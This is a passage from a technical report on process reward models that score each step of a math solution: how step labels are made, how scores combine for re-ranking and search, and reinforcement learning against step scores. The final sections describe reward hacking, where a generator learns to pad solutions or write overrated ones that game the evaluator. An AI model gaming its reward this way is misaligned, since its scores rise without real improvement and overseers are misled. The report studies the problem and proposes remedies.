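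These labels are useful even though no person checks the steps. Reinforcement learning with rewards from Math-Shepherd's PRM raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Also using the PRM to choose among the trained model's solutions raised accuracy to 43.5%.

They also take a lot of computation. Labelling every step of a 16-step solution with 8 rollouts each takes 128 continuations. Luo and colleagues reduce this with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, which searches for the first error by repeatedly halving the solution. Suppose an eight-line solution first goes wrong at line 7:

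1. From the end of line 4, 2 of 8 continuations succeed, so the algorithm assumes lines 1 to 4 are correct and looks later.
2. From the end of line 6, 4 of 8 succeed, so the error must be in line 7 or 8.
3. From the end of line 7, none succeeds, so the algorithm marks line 7 as the first error.

That takes 24 continuations where labelling every line would take 64. For a 16-step solution the numbers are about 32 and 128.

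OmegaPRM also keeps every continuation it generates. A failed continuation is itself a wrong solution with a first error somewhere, so the algorithm can search it in turn, and the solutions to one problem grow into a tree. It prefers failed continuations that begin from promising positions, which is the same idea as PRM800K's convincing wrong solutions. The preference is

Q = 0.5^(1 − c) × 0.9^(length/500),

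where c is the success rate at the starting position and length is the number of tokens in the continuation. A failed continuation of 500 tokens scores about 0.76 if it began where 6 of 8 attempts succeed, and about 0.49 if it began where only 1 of 8 does. A separate bonus favours positions that the algorithm has rarely visited. With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and the exhaustive method 200,000. Halving alone can't account for a 75-fold gain on solutions of this length, so most of it presumably comes from reusing continuations.

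Luo and colleagues report that their PRM outperformed one trained on PRM800K. They tested each PRM by using it to weight a vote among 64 solutions from Google's Gemini Pro for each of 500 MATH problems. The system solved 69.4% of the problems with their PRM and 67.6% with the other, a difference of nine problems. An unweighted majority vote solved 67.2%. The training data also differed, since PRM800K contains only solutions by OpenAI's generator, while OmegaPRM's labels came from the Gemini model under test. The result shows that automatic labels can compete with human ones in this setting, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate.

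### Correctness and the chance of success

Rollout labels are wrong most often on hard problems. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the generator finishes it successfully only 5% of the time. The probability that all 8 continuations fail, so that the correct step is labeled incorrect, is 0.95^8, or about 66%. If the generator succeeds 1% of the time, the probability rises to 92%. If it succeeds half the time, this almost never happens.

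More rollouts make this mistake rarer but require much more computation. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the program needs 59 continuations when the success rate is 5%, and 299 when it is 1%. In OmegaPRM, a false zero also misdirects the search for the error. If all the continuations from the midpoint fail by bad luck, the search moves to the first half of the solution and marks a line there as wrong, even though every line in that half may be correct.

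Soft labels don't fix this. With unlimited rollouts, the soft label for the step above would be exactly 0.05. That would be a perfect estimate of the chance of success but a badly misleading judgement of the step, because a serious blunder on an easier problem might get the same label.

Wrong steps can also get good labels. In the fraction problem from the start of this report, a generator that continues from the faulty line "5x = 6x − 7" might correct the error using the line above and arrive at 14. One such recovery in 8 attempts is enough for a hard label of 1. Guessing has the same effect. On a yes-or-no question, at least one of 8 random guesses will be right 99.6% of the time, whether or not the step is correct.

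A rollout label measures the chance of success, which depends on the step, the problem and the generator that continues from it, whereas correctness depends only on the argument so far. If a stronger generator continues the same partial solution, the label rises even though the steps are no more correct.

A PRM trained on rollouts is similar to an ORM because both estimate a partial solution's chance of reaching a correct final answer. The ORM's training label for a partial solution is in effect a rollout label with K = 1, and extra rollouts only make the estimate less noisy. This estimate is useful for deciding which of several partial solutions to continue, but it's much less suitable for deciding whether an argument is sound.

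Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2026), in *SPARE*, compared rollout labels with their own hand labels on 30 GSM8K solutions and 56 MATH solutions. The labels agreed on 87.3% of steps in GSM8K and 76.4% in the harder MATH. Most of the disagreement came from rollouts labelling correct steps as wrong, as the arithmetic above predicts. Rollouts labelled as correct only 67% of the correct steps that a reader could check against a single line of the reference solution, and 51% of those that needed several lines. The sample is small, and the Llama 3 model they fine-tuned solved only about a fifth of MATH problems at the first attempt, so a stronger generator would probably have produced better labels.

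The same pattern appears in evaluators trained on such labels. ProcessBench is a benchmark on which an evaluator must find the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the evaluator's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* collects results for many evaluators, including two built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The problems become harder from left to right:

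| Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The two score nearly the same on grade-school problems but very differently on olympiad problems. Other differences between the datasets, such as which generator wrote the solutions, could explain some of this. Math-Shepherd's own PRM, which has a different base model, declines less steeply, from 29.5 on MATH to 23.8 on Omni-MATH.

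Cleaning the labels helps. *SCAN* (2025) trains the PRM to tolerate noise in rollout labels. A version built on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, scored 81.3 on GSM8K and 45.0 on Omni-MATH. Without any PRM training, the same model scored 64.8 and 58.1 when prompted to judge the steps. Training on rollouts therefore made it better at judging the easier GSM8K problems but worse at judging the harder Omni-MATH ones. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted model could write out its reasoning first, while the trained PRM only outputs scores.

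### Using a known solution more directly

A program that has the answer key, or a complete solution, can label steps without running hundreds of continuations.

In SPARE, a method from Rizvi and colleagues, a language model matches each step of a new solution to the relevant lines of a reference solution, explains the comparison and labels the step. The instructions allow for a step that merges several reference lines or takes a different but valid route. SPARE's labels agreed with human labels about as often as those from rollouts did (87.5% on GSM8K, 76.2% on MATH) and took less than half as many tokens to produce. SPARE tended to accept wrong steps, while rollouts tended to reject correct ones.

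That leniency carried over to the evaluators. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, a SPARE-trained PRM based on Llama 3 correctly passed 91.6% of sound solutions but located the error in only 6.1% of flawed ones. Rizvi and colleagues write that their PRMs consistently match or beat the one trained on PRM800K at recognising sound solutions, but their figures only partly support this. The Llama 3 version is slightly ahead on MATH and OlympiadBench and behind on Omni-MATH, and a smaller version based on Qwen2.5 is slightly behind on all three. A high score on sound solutions also means little when an evaluator rarely flags errors. SPARE needs a written solution to every training problem, so it can't produce labels for problems beyond the existing demonstrations.

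A cheaper method needs only the answer. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, look at the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer before and after it reads a step:

r = [log p(correct answer | problem, step) − log p(correct answer | problem)] − [the same change for wrong answers, on average].

If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves the probability of a wrong one, its reward is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. This method took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than using 8 rollouts per step, and the resulting PRM judged steps at least as well. The labels are noisy for early steps, when the model can't predict the answer well. They also measure whether a step moves the model's prediction towards the reference answer, so like rollouts they can reward a bad argument that leads to the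 right number.

### Labels from a stronger model

A capable language model can also read each solution and mark the wrong steps. *SCAN* describes this as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller PRM. The larger model can label a correct step on a hard problem as correct even if no continuation from that step would have reached the answer.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from the Qwen team, compared the main sources of step labels. PRMs trained on rollout labels did worse than those trained on labels from a judge model or from humans. The paper attributes this to noise and to the fact that rollouts depend on the generator, which can reach right answers through wrong steps.

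The team then combined rollouts with a judge. From 860,000 labelled solutions, it kept only the roughly 40% where both methods agreed on where the first error was. On ProcessBench, which tests the ability to find errors, a PRM trained on this smaller set did much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. But the three PRMs performed almost equally well when the team used them to pick the best of several solutions.

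A hypothetical example shows why agreement between rollouts and a judge is a strong filter. Suppose each solution has ten steps and one error, which rollouts locate 60% of the time and the judge locates 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and equally likely to fall on any of the other steps, both locate the error in 48% of solutions and agree on the same wrong step in less than 1%. About 98% of the labels kept would then be right.

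In practice, though, the judge and the rollouts don't make mistakes independently. Both can miss a subtle error. Rollouts also tend to reject correct steps on hard problems, so a good judge will disagree with them there and the filter will discard those solutions. The remaining data probably lean towards easier problems. Luo and colleagues explicitly remove the hardest questions to reduce noise, which is sensible but leaves the PRM with the fewest examples of the problems where its judgement would be most valuable.

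A judge model also mislabels steps when it can't recognize the errors in them, and judges do worse on harder problems. In the ProcessBench results, GPT-5.4, given only a prompt, scored 89.8 on GSM8K and 69.1 on the harder Omni-MATH. Developers of the strongest model have no stronger model to use as a judge.

### Labels from formal tools

A program can check each step of reasoning written in a formal language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses such checks to build FoVer-40K, a training set drawn from logic problems and formal proofs. According to *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026), the tools are Z3, which decides whether logical constraints can hold together, and Isabelle, which checks mathematical proofs.

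A generator given the premises "every square is a rectangle" and "this figure is a rectangle" might conclude that the figure is a square. Z3 can show that this step is invalid because the premises allow a rectangle that isn't a square. The label doesn't depend on anyone supplying the answer to a larger problem, or on how likely the generator was to finish that problem. Of the sources in this section, this kind of check comes closest to labelling correctness itself.

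People mostly want PRMs for reasoning in ordinary language, but FoVer trains them to spot errors in formal steps and relies on that skill transferring to informal ones. On widely used informal benchmarks, PRMs trained this way did better on average than the baseline PRMs. This is encouraging, but the labels don't guarantee transfer. Many mistakes in word problems occur when the generator misreads the question, before any formal inference begins, and a tool that starts from formal premises can't detect them.

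Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) pursue a related aim in *Beyond Outcome Verification* with what they call verifiable process reward models, designed for structured reasoning. Formal checkers can also verify entire proofs, which raises different questions, discussed later in this report.

### Learning to judge steps without step labels

Some recent methods use no step labels. As the previous section described, an ORM can learn to recognise bad steps because doing so helps it predict the answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* introduces TIPS, a training method that uses this effect deliberately.

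The evaluator reads a solution and writes out its reasoning, then a label for each step, and finally a verdict on the outcome. It gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the step labels. But the evaluator makes several attempts at each solution, and training reinforces everything it wrote in the attempts that did better than the others, including its checks of the steps. Careful checking therefore becomes more common if it leads to correct verdicts more often.

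TIPS trained a thinking version of Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length before it answers, on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome. This raised the model's ProcessBench average from 60.3 to 85.2, higher than every other trained PRM in the comparison, including a 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM that learned from rollouts and a judge (78.3). It also beat prompted versions of GPT-5.4 (79.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3), but not OpenAI's o1-mini (87.9). On the hard problems in Omni-MATH, it still scored 80.0.

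The written reasoning seems essential. A version that output labels without reasoning gained 0.7 points on ProcessBench, while the version with reasoning gained 13.9 in the same experiment. Two earlier methods that also learn from outcomes but don't write out their checks averaged only 45.3 and 41.5, even with 197,000 solutions.

Training without step labels, as in TIPS, depends on a base model that can already check steps reasonably well. Outcome rewards then strengthen that habit. With a weaker starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, verdicts on whole solutions improved quickly, while judgements of individual steps peaked early and then got worse. The model had apparently learned to tell that a solution was wrong without locating the error. The TIPS paper suggests stopping training once the verdicts no longer improve and the written reasoning starts to get shorter, which can be checked without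 step labels.

The method also helps less where steps and outcomes are loosely connected. On a benchmark of software agents that use tools, the average gains for three models ranged from 2.5 to 5.4 points, and one model got worse at one of the four tasks. An agent can fail because it never looked something up, in which case no step is clearly wrong.

TIPS still requires knowing which solutions in its training set were right. The same is true of rollouts and answer probabilities, and none of these methods can produce new labels for a problem whose answer nobody knows. People, judge models and formal tools can produce them. However, people have so far had the answer available while labeling, a judge model has to be capable enough for the problem, and a formal tool needs a formal statement.

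| Source of labels | A person? | A known answer? | A stronger model? | A formal language? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels | Yes, for every solution | Shown to labellers in both studies | No | No |
| Rollouts | No | Yes | No | No |
| Answer probabilities | No | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison with a reference solution | Usually, to write the solution | Yes, with the full working | No | No |
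| Judge model | No | Not in principle | Yes | No |
| Agreement of rollouts and judge | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Formal tools | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outcome training with written checks | No | Yes | No, but the base model must already check steps fairly well | No |

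## How does an evaluator pick the best of many solutions?

A generator samples its words partly at random, so repeated attempts at one problem produce different solutions, and a few may be right even when most are wrong. Re-ranking takes advantage of this by choosing among N solutions. The PRM scores the steps of each solution, a formula combines those scores into one number per solution, and a selection rule uses these numbers to choose an answer. Answering a question this way takes at least N times as much computation as generating a single solution.

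### Reducing the step scores to one number

For a solution whose steps score r_1, …, r_T, four common formulas are:

- product: r_1 × r_2 × … × r_T
- minimum: the smallest of the scores
- mean: (r_1 + … + r_T) / T
- last step: r_T

They can disagree badly. In the faulty fraction solution at the start of this report, the first four lines scored 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.04. Suppose line 5 scores 0.90 because it follows correctly from line 4, which is wrong. The table compares that solution with three invented ones.

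| Solution | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five lines, clear error at line 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Five lines, all at 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Twenty lines, all at 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Five lines, line 3 at 0.70, the rest at 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Averaging the line scores can hide a fatal error, especially in a long solution. If one line scores 0.04 and nineteen others score 0.98, the mean is still 0.93. The product and the minimum are both low in this case, but the product penalizes length more. Under the product, a twenty-line solution with no doubtful lines can score about the same as a five-line solution with a very doubtful one.

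Multiplying a PRM's line scores together penalizes longer solutions. This is sometimes right, because if each line really has a 2% chance of being wrong, a longer argument is more likely to contain an error. But a PRM may give 0.98 to lines that are plainly correct, and a generator can write the same argument in five lines or twenty. The twenty-line version then gets a lower score only because of how it is written.

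The choice between product and minimum made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' results. Replacing the product with the minimum lowered their PRM's accuracy from 78.2% to 77.6%, a gap of three problems out of 500. When they counted neutral steps as negative, the product gave 77.4% and the minimum 77.8%. They kept the product and noted its slight bias against solutions with many steps.

The last-step score is more sensitive to how the PRM was trained. Sun and colleagues found that it did not work very well for PRMs trained on human labels from PRM800K, but worked much better for PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. This is likely because the two kinds of PRM produce scores that mean different things. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that the correctness of steps after the first error is ill-defined, because they inherit the mistake. PRM800K has no labels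 for those steps, so a PRM trained on it has never learned what to output for line 5 above, and the last-step score may depend on that line.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), by contrast, defines step quality as the probability that the final answer is correct given the problem and the steps so far, which is what rollout labels estimate. Under that definition, the last score already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying all the scores would count the same doubt repeatedly. For example, if a problem is hard and the generator has a 50% chance of success after each of the first four steps, the product is at most 0.0625, even if the fifth step completes a perfect solution.

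### Conditional reward modelling

Training an ordinary PRM adjusts each step score separately, so the product of the scores may not match how often such solutions are correct. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) proposes conditional reward modelling, which trains the product itself.

Their evaluator outputs h(t), the probability that step t is the first to go wrong, given that no earlier step did. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a solution of T steps never goes wrong is

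S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

The probability that the first error is at step t is h(t) times the probability that no earlier step has an error. If h is 0.02, 0.05 and 0.60 for the steps of a three-step solution, the probabilities that the first error is at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.56. The remaining 0.37 is S(3), the probability that the solution is right. When a T-step solution has the right final answer, training raises S(T). If the final answer is wrong, training lowers S(T) and raises the probability that the first error is at the step marked in the labels.

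Zhang and colleagues overstate the contrast with earlier PRMs when they write that most of them, including OpenAI's, assess each step in isolation. Those PRMs also read the preceding steps before scoring one, and OpenAI's also multiplied its step scores. The new method differs in that the final answer helps train the product of those scores. It assumes that a solution with a right answer has no wrong steps, so it trains the evaluator to treat false positive solutions as flawless.

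The conditional model's gain over an ordinary PRM trained on the same data was modest. Both evaluators were built on a small Qwen model. With 128 solutions per problem, the conditional model chose a correct answer on 56.6% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 54.6% for the PRM. With 8 solutions per problem, the PRM was slightly ahead.

Without the labels that locate the first error, the conditional model was trained only to predict the outcome through S(T). It fell to 38.2% with 128 solutions, below an unweighted majority vote (44.8%). Restoring a tenth of the location labels raised it to 47.6%. Although the chain rule connects steps to the outcome, training on outcomes alone did not teach the model to locate the error in this experiment.

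### Best-of-N, weighted voting and the hallway problem

Write R(s) for a solution's overall score. Best-of-N returns the answer of the one solution with the highest score:

choose the answer of the solution s_i that maximises R(s_i).

Weighted voting pools the solutions that agree:

choose the answer a that maximises the sum of R(s_i) over all solutions s_i whose answer is a.

If every R(s_i) is 1, weighted voting becomes an ordinary majority vote.

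Sun and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator rejected the most common answer. A robot takes 2.5 hours to travel 1 kilometre, and the task is to find the length in metres of a hallway it travels down in 90 seconds at the same speed. The robot covers 400 metres an hour, and 90 seconds is a fortieth of an hour, so the hallway is 10 metres long. The most common answer was 36, from solutions that set 1/2.5 equal to x/90, mixing kilometres per hour with metres per second.

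| Answer | Votes | Total score | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 (wrong) | 139 | 11.3 | 0.08 |
| 10 (right) | 99 | 23.7 | 0.24 |

A majority vote returns the wrong answer, 36, while weighted voting returns the right one, 10. The evaluator was trained with both step labels and outcome labels, but only on problems easier than this one. It scored one of the wrong solutions at 0.000067 and one of the right ones at 0.74, but the average scores were much closer together, with right solutions scoring about three times as high as wrong ones. That was enough for the right answer to win, because the wrong answer had only 1.4 times as many votes.

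Weighted voting beat best-of-N throughout Sun and colleagues' experiments, whereas Lightman and colleagues found that adding votes to their PRM's scores brought no noticeable improvement. Sun and colleagues suspect that their weaker base model, working on difficult problems, produced a less effective evaluator. That makes sense, because best-of-N depends only on the highest score, so one badly overrated solution can spoil the result. In a weighted vote, an overrated solution adds at most 1 to its answer's total. Sun and colleagues scored each solution by the product of its step scores for weighted voting and by the minimum for best-of-N, because these worked best in their tests.

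Choosing a solution by an evaluator's scores can also be less accurate than taking a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues tried best-of-100 on 234 questions from recent exams that their models could not have seen in training. On the AMC competition questions, a majority vote got 32.8% right, the ORM 49.1% and the PRM 53.2%. But on the 45 calculus questions, a majority vote got 80.0% right, the ORM only 68.9% and the PRM 86.7%.

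An evaluator can be good at judging steps without being as good at choosing solutions. When Sun and colleagues tested their evaluators on balanced sets of right and wrong examples, the PRM classified 80.4% of steps correctly but only 63.5% of whole solutions, while the ORM classified 64.3% of steps and 71.7% of solutions correctly. The evaluator trained on both kinds of label got 79.8% of steps and 74.4% of solutions right, and was the best of the three at re-ranking.

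### Evaluators that write out their checks

The evaluators described so far read a solution once and output numbers. Others write an explanation before each verdict, so they can first redo a calculation or try a counterexample. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such evaluator, ThinkPRM, and compares it with a PRM that outputs only numbers and was made from the same base model.

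Prompting a reasoning model to check solutions, with no further training, worked poorly. Changing a few words of the instructions could move its score by 3 to 4 points. Sometimes the model solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, or repeated itself until it ran out of space without reaching a verdict. Khalifa and colleagues mostly fixed this with a small amount of training:

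1. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote checks of solutions from PRM800K.
2. A program kept a check only if its verdict on every step matched the human label and it was not too long.
3. After collecting 1,000 such checks, which cover about 8,000 step labels, the researchers fine-tuned ThinkPRM on them.

The number-only PRM trained on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 step labels by the ThinkPRM paper's count. ThinkPRM still beat it by up to 8 points at finding errors in the harder parts of ProcessBench. When the evaluators guided a search on MATH problems, a small ThinkPRM led by about 5 points. It also led by 8 points on 86 physics questions and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems, though it had trained only on mathematics. Those two test sets are small, so the leads amount to about seven questions and nine problems.

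The base model could already reason at length, and the 8,000 labels were mainly used to select good examples of checking for it to imitate, so this result doesn't mean that 8,000 labels can teach a model to judge reasoning. The labels still mattered, because when the researchers kept checks based only on whether the final verdict was right, ignoring the individual steps, they collected nearly twice as many checks but got a substantially worse evaluator.

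*GenPRM* (2025) adds code execution to the written check. Its evaluator reasons about a step, writes code to test it and runs the code. The step's score is the probability that the evaluator assigns to the word "Yes" given the result. Code can check whether 12 × 17 is 204, but like the formal tools in the previous section, it helps less when the generator has misread the question.

The main drawback of written checks is the compute they require. A number-only PRM scores all the steps in a single pass over the solution, while ThinkPRM typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per check. If 64 solutions have 500 tokens each and each check takes 3,000, the generator writes 32,000 tokens and the evaluator writes 192,000. The generator could use those 192,000 tokens to write 384 more solutions. Whether the checks are a better use of the tokens depends on how much the extra solutions would help. In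 Zhang and colleagues' experiment, extra solutions would have helped little, since majority voting got slightly worse between 8 and 128 solutions and the ordinary PRM barely improved.

An evaluator that writes out its checks can also use extra computation to check the same solution several times. In Khalifa and colleagues' search, averaging four independent checks per solution raised accuracy by more than 5 points. Having the evaluator review its own check worked about as well for the same number of tokens, though independent checks did slightly better in some cases.

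Khalifa and colleagues report two weaknesses in ThinkPRM that directly affect re-ranking. Its scores tend to cluster near 0 or 1, so many solutions can end up almost tied at the top. After judging one step wrong, it also becomes more likely to mark later steps wrong, so a mistaken early judgment can give a sound solution a low score.

### Searching one step at a time

Re-ranking happens only after the solutions are complete, by which time the generator may have written hundreds of tokens that build on an error in line 2. Step-by-step search uses the PRM earlier. In beam search, the most common version, the generator proposes several candidates for the first step, the PRM scores them, and the program keeps only the best few. The generator then proposes several continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are finished.

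A simplified calculation shows when this helps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the generator gets each one right 70% of the time, and no solution recovers from a wrong step. A complete attempt then succeeds only 2.8% of the time. With a budget of 40 steps:

- Re-ranking can afford four complete solutions. The chance that any of them is right is 11%, which is the most that even a perfect evaluator could achieve.
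- Search can afford four candidates for each step, keeping one. At least one candidate is right 99% of the time, so a perfect evaluator would reach a right solution 92% of the time.

But search needs the evaluator to be right at every step. If it picks a right candidate only 90% of the time when one is available, the success rate falls from 92% to 32%. That still beats re-ranking on this budget. With 1,050 steps, re-ranking can generate 105 complete solutions, which include a right one 95% of the time. An evaluator that judges finished solutions well could then outperform this narrow search. Keeping several partial solutions at each step makes the search less vulnerable to the evaluator's mistakes but takes more computation.

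So search works better when the generator rarely produces a complete correct solution but can manage individual steps, and the PRM judges partial solutions well. Re-ranking is safer when the generator often succeeds, or when a good opening is hard to recognise before seeing the later steps.

Better evaluators improve search. In Zhang and colleagues' beam search on MATH problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, increasing the number of samples from 4 to 100 raised accuracy from 52.1% to 60.1% with an ordinary PRM and from 56.1% to 64.1% with the conditional model. They point out that beam search needs to compare both continuations of the same opening and different approaches, and that comparing approaches requires scores that mean the same thing across solutions. More search didn't always improve accuracy, which fell from 38.1% to 36.7% over the same range with Llama 3.1-8B and an ORM.

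### How evaluator errors limit re-ranking

Suppose a share p of the generator's solutions to a problem are right. An evaluator accepts right solutions at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Out of N solutions, it accepts about Npt right ones and N(1 − p)f wrong ones, so the probability that an accepted solution is right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of right solutions (t = 0.9) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). If half of 1,000 solutions are right, it accepts 450 right ones and 25 wrong ones, so an accepted solution is right 95% of the time. If only 1% are right, it accepts 9 right ones and about 50 wrong ones, so an accepted solution is right only 15% of the time. The evaluator's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second, wrong solutions far outnumber right ones.

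N cancels out of the formula, so sampling more solutions and accepting one at random doesn't make it more likely to be right. For the accepted solution to have a 95% chance of being right when p is 1%, the evaluator would have to accept fewer than about one wrong solution in 2,000. In practice, f probably rises as problems get harder, because the errors are harder to spot, in which case the formula with a fixed f overestimates that chance.

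A graded score can partly solve this problem, because the program can take only the highest-scored solutions instead of any that pass a yes-or-no test. This helps if wrong solutions are rarer at the top of the range. The results of OpenAI's PRM improved steadily as the number of solutions rose to 1,860, which suggests that they were. In one example, the generator solved a trigonometry problem only 0.1% of the time, so perhaps two of the 1,860 solutions were right, and the PRM ranked a right one first. Lightman and colleagues say that they picked such examples by hand, so the example shows that a PRM can find a rare correct solution but not how often it does.

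Voting helps if the accepted wrong solutions have different answers. When p is 1%, nine accepted solutions with the right answer will outvote 50 wrong ones spread evenly over 20 answers. The right answer will lose if most of the 50 contain the same tempting mistake, as the solutions answering 36 did in the hallway problem.

Repeated checks help if the evaluator's errors are random. If two checks err independently and the program requires both to accept, the chance of accepting a correct solution (t) becomes 0.81 and the chance of accepting a wrong one (f) becomes 0.0025. This raises the share of accepted solutions that are correct from 15% to 77%. But many errors aren't random. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, the generator had to solve 32x − 4x² = 12x. It subtracted 12x from the left side only, then subtracted it again, and got x = 2 instead of 5. The PRM accepted the step, and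 running it again on the same text would give the same score.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how large the combined effect of these errors can be. The figures are percentages of 500 MATH problems. The last row is the score a perfect selector would get, which is the percentage of problems for which at least one of the N solutions had the right answer.

| Method of choosing | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
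| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 46.2 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| ORM | 51.6 | 51.8 | 49.2 |
| PRM | 54.2 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| Conditional reward model | 53.0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Perfect selector | 73.8 | 84.6 | 90.2 |

As the pool grew from 8 to 128 solutions, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose by 16 points, but the PRM's accuracy rose by only 0.4 points and the conditional model's by 3.6. The evaluators failed to pick out most of the new right answers. The last row is slightly inflated because it also counts right answers reached by luck, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 30 points. These were small evaluators trained on rollout labels, and a stronger one would close some of the gap.

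Even a perfect evaluator can only choose from what the generator writes. If each solution has probability p of being right, the chance that N solutions include a right one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the trigonometry problem, that is about 10% with 100 solutions and 84% with 1,860. If p is zero, generating more solutions doesn't help. Sun and colleagues found that with enough samples their generators produced a right answer to nearly all of the easiest MATH problems, but not to many of the hardest, even with about a thousand attempts. Step-by-step search can assemble a solution that the generator would almost never write in one go, but the generator still has to propose every step.

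## Does reinforcement learning against step scores work?

The step scores used for re-ranking can also serve as rewards for training the generator. In published experiments, the simplest version of this training ruined the generator within a few dozen updates. More careful versions have matched training on final-answer rewards or beaten it by a few points, nearly always using an answer key.

### The training loop

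Most of this work uses roughly the loop that Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Stop Summation*:

1. The generator writes several solutions to a problem (8 in their experiments).
2. A PRM scores every step, giving r_1, …, r_T for a solution of T steps.
3. A program converts the scores into returns. A step's return is its credit for its own quality and for what follows it. The standard formula is G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.
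4. The program subtracts a baseline computed from the other solutions to the same problem. The result is an estimate of the step's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the generator usually writes.
5. An update makes the tokens in steps with positive advantages more likely and the tokens in steps with negative advantages less likely. A penalty discourages the generator from drifting far from its starting point.

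A final-answer reward gives each solution only one number. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the advantage of solution i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and every token in the solution gets that advantage, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. If 2 of 8 solutions are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then reinforces a pointless or false line in a right solution as strongly as the line that solved the problem.

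If all 8 solutions are wrong, their rewards are identical and the generator learns nothing from them. This happens often. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had no correct solution among its samples for 45.6% of the MATH training problems. After one pass of GRPO training, the figure was still 39.9%. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, it fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%. Step scores are attractive here because they can still be higher for a nearly correct solution than for a hopeless one.

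### Why training finds more of the evaluator's errors

Suppose a PRM badly overrates one odd kind of solution, which the generator writes once in 10,000 attempts. Best-of-100 re-ranking would encounter it on about 1% of problems, and that rate would stay the same because re-ranking doesn't change the generator. Cheng and colleagues used 64 problems with 8 solutions each per update, so training with batches of that size would encounter it about once every 20 updates at first, but each encounter would make it more likely. If its frequency doubled each time, 13 doublings would make it most of what the generator writes, and the later doublings would come much faster than the first.

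Re-ranking can only select overrated solutions that are already in a fixed pool, but training against a PRM's scores makes the generator write more of them. The score then rises without the generator doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. A PRM that stays fixed during training also becomes less reliable as the generator changes, because it learned from solutions that the generator no longer writes.

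### Adding up the scores rewards padding

The standard return adds up the scores of later steps, so it favors longer solutions. Ten trivial steps that score 0.9 each total 9, while three useful steps at 0.95 total 2.85. Discounting with γ = 0.9 only narrows the gap, to about 5.9 versus 2.6.

Summing line scores can also rank a solution with a fatal error above a correct one. The faulty fraction solution's five line scores total 3.88, even though one of them is only 0.04, while a flawless three-line solution scoring 0.98 per line totals 2.94.

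Letting the PRM give negative scores to wrong steps doesn't fix the problem, as an example from Cheng and colleagues' training shows. The first three steps of a nine-step solution discuss the approach, and the other six try to carry it out, with some errors. When the scores are added up, the first three steps get returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the other six all get negative returns. Updating on these returns makes the generator discuss problems more and solve them less, which Cheng and colleagues call "only thinking, not solving".

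The training runs with summed scores collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to around 30, below the generator's 39.5 before reinforcement learning. Adding final-answer rewards for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues' remedy, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. If w is the lowest-scoring step in a solution of n steps, the return becomes

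G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 for t > w.

Steps before w share its low score because they led up to it. Steps after w get nothing because they can't change the minimum. In the faulty fraction solution, lines 1 to 4 now get 0.04 and line 5 gets 0. The padded solution gets 0.9 and the useful one 0.95, so padding no longer gives a higher return. In the nine-step example, every step gets a negative return, and the first wrong step gets the most negative one.

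In practice, the program multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as before:

r_i* = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T).

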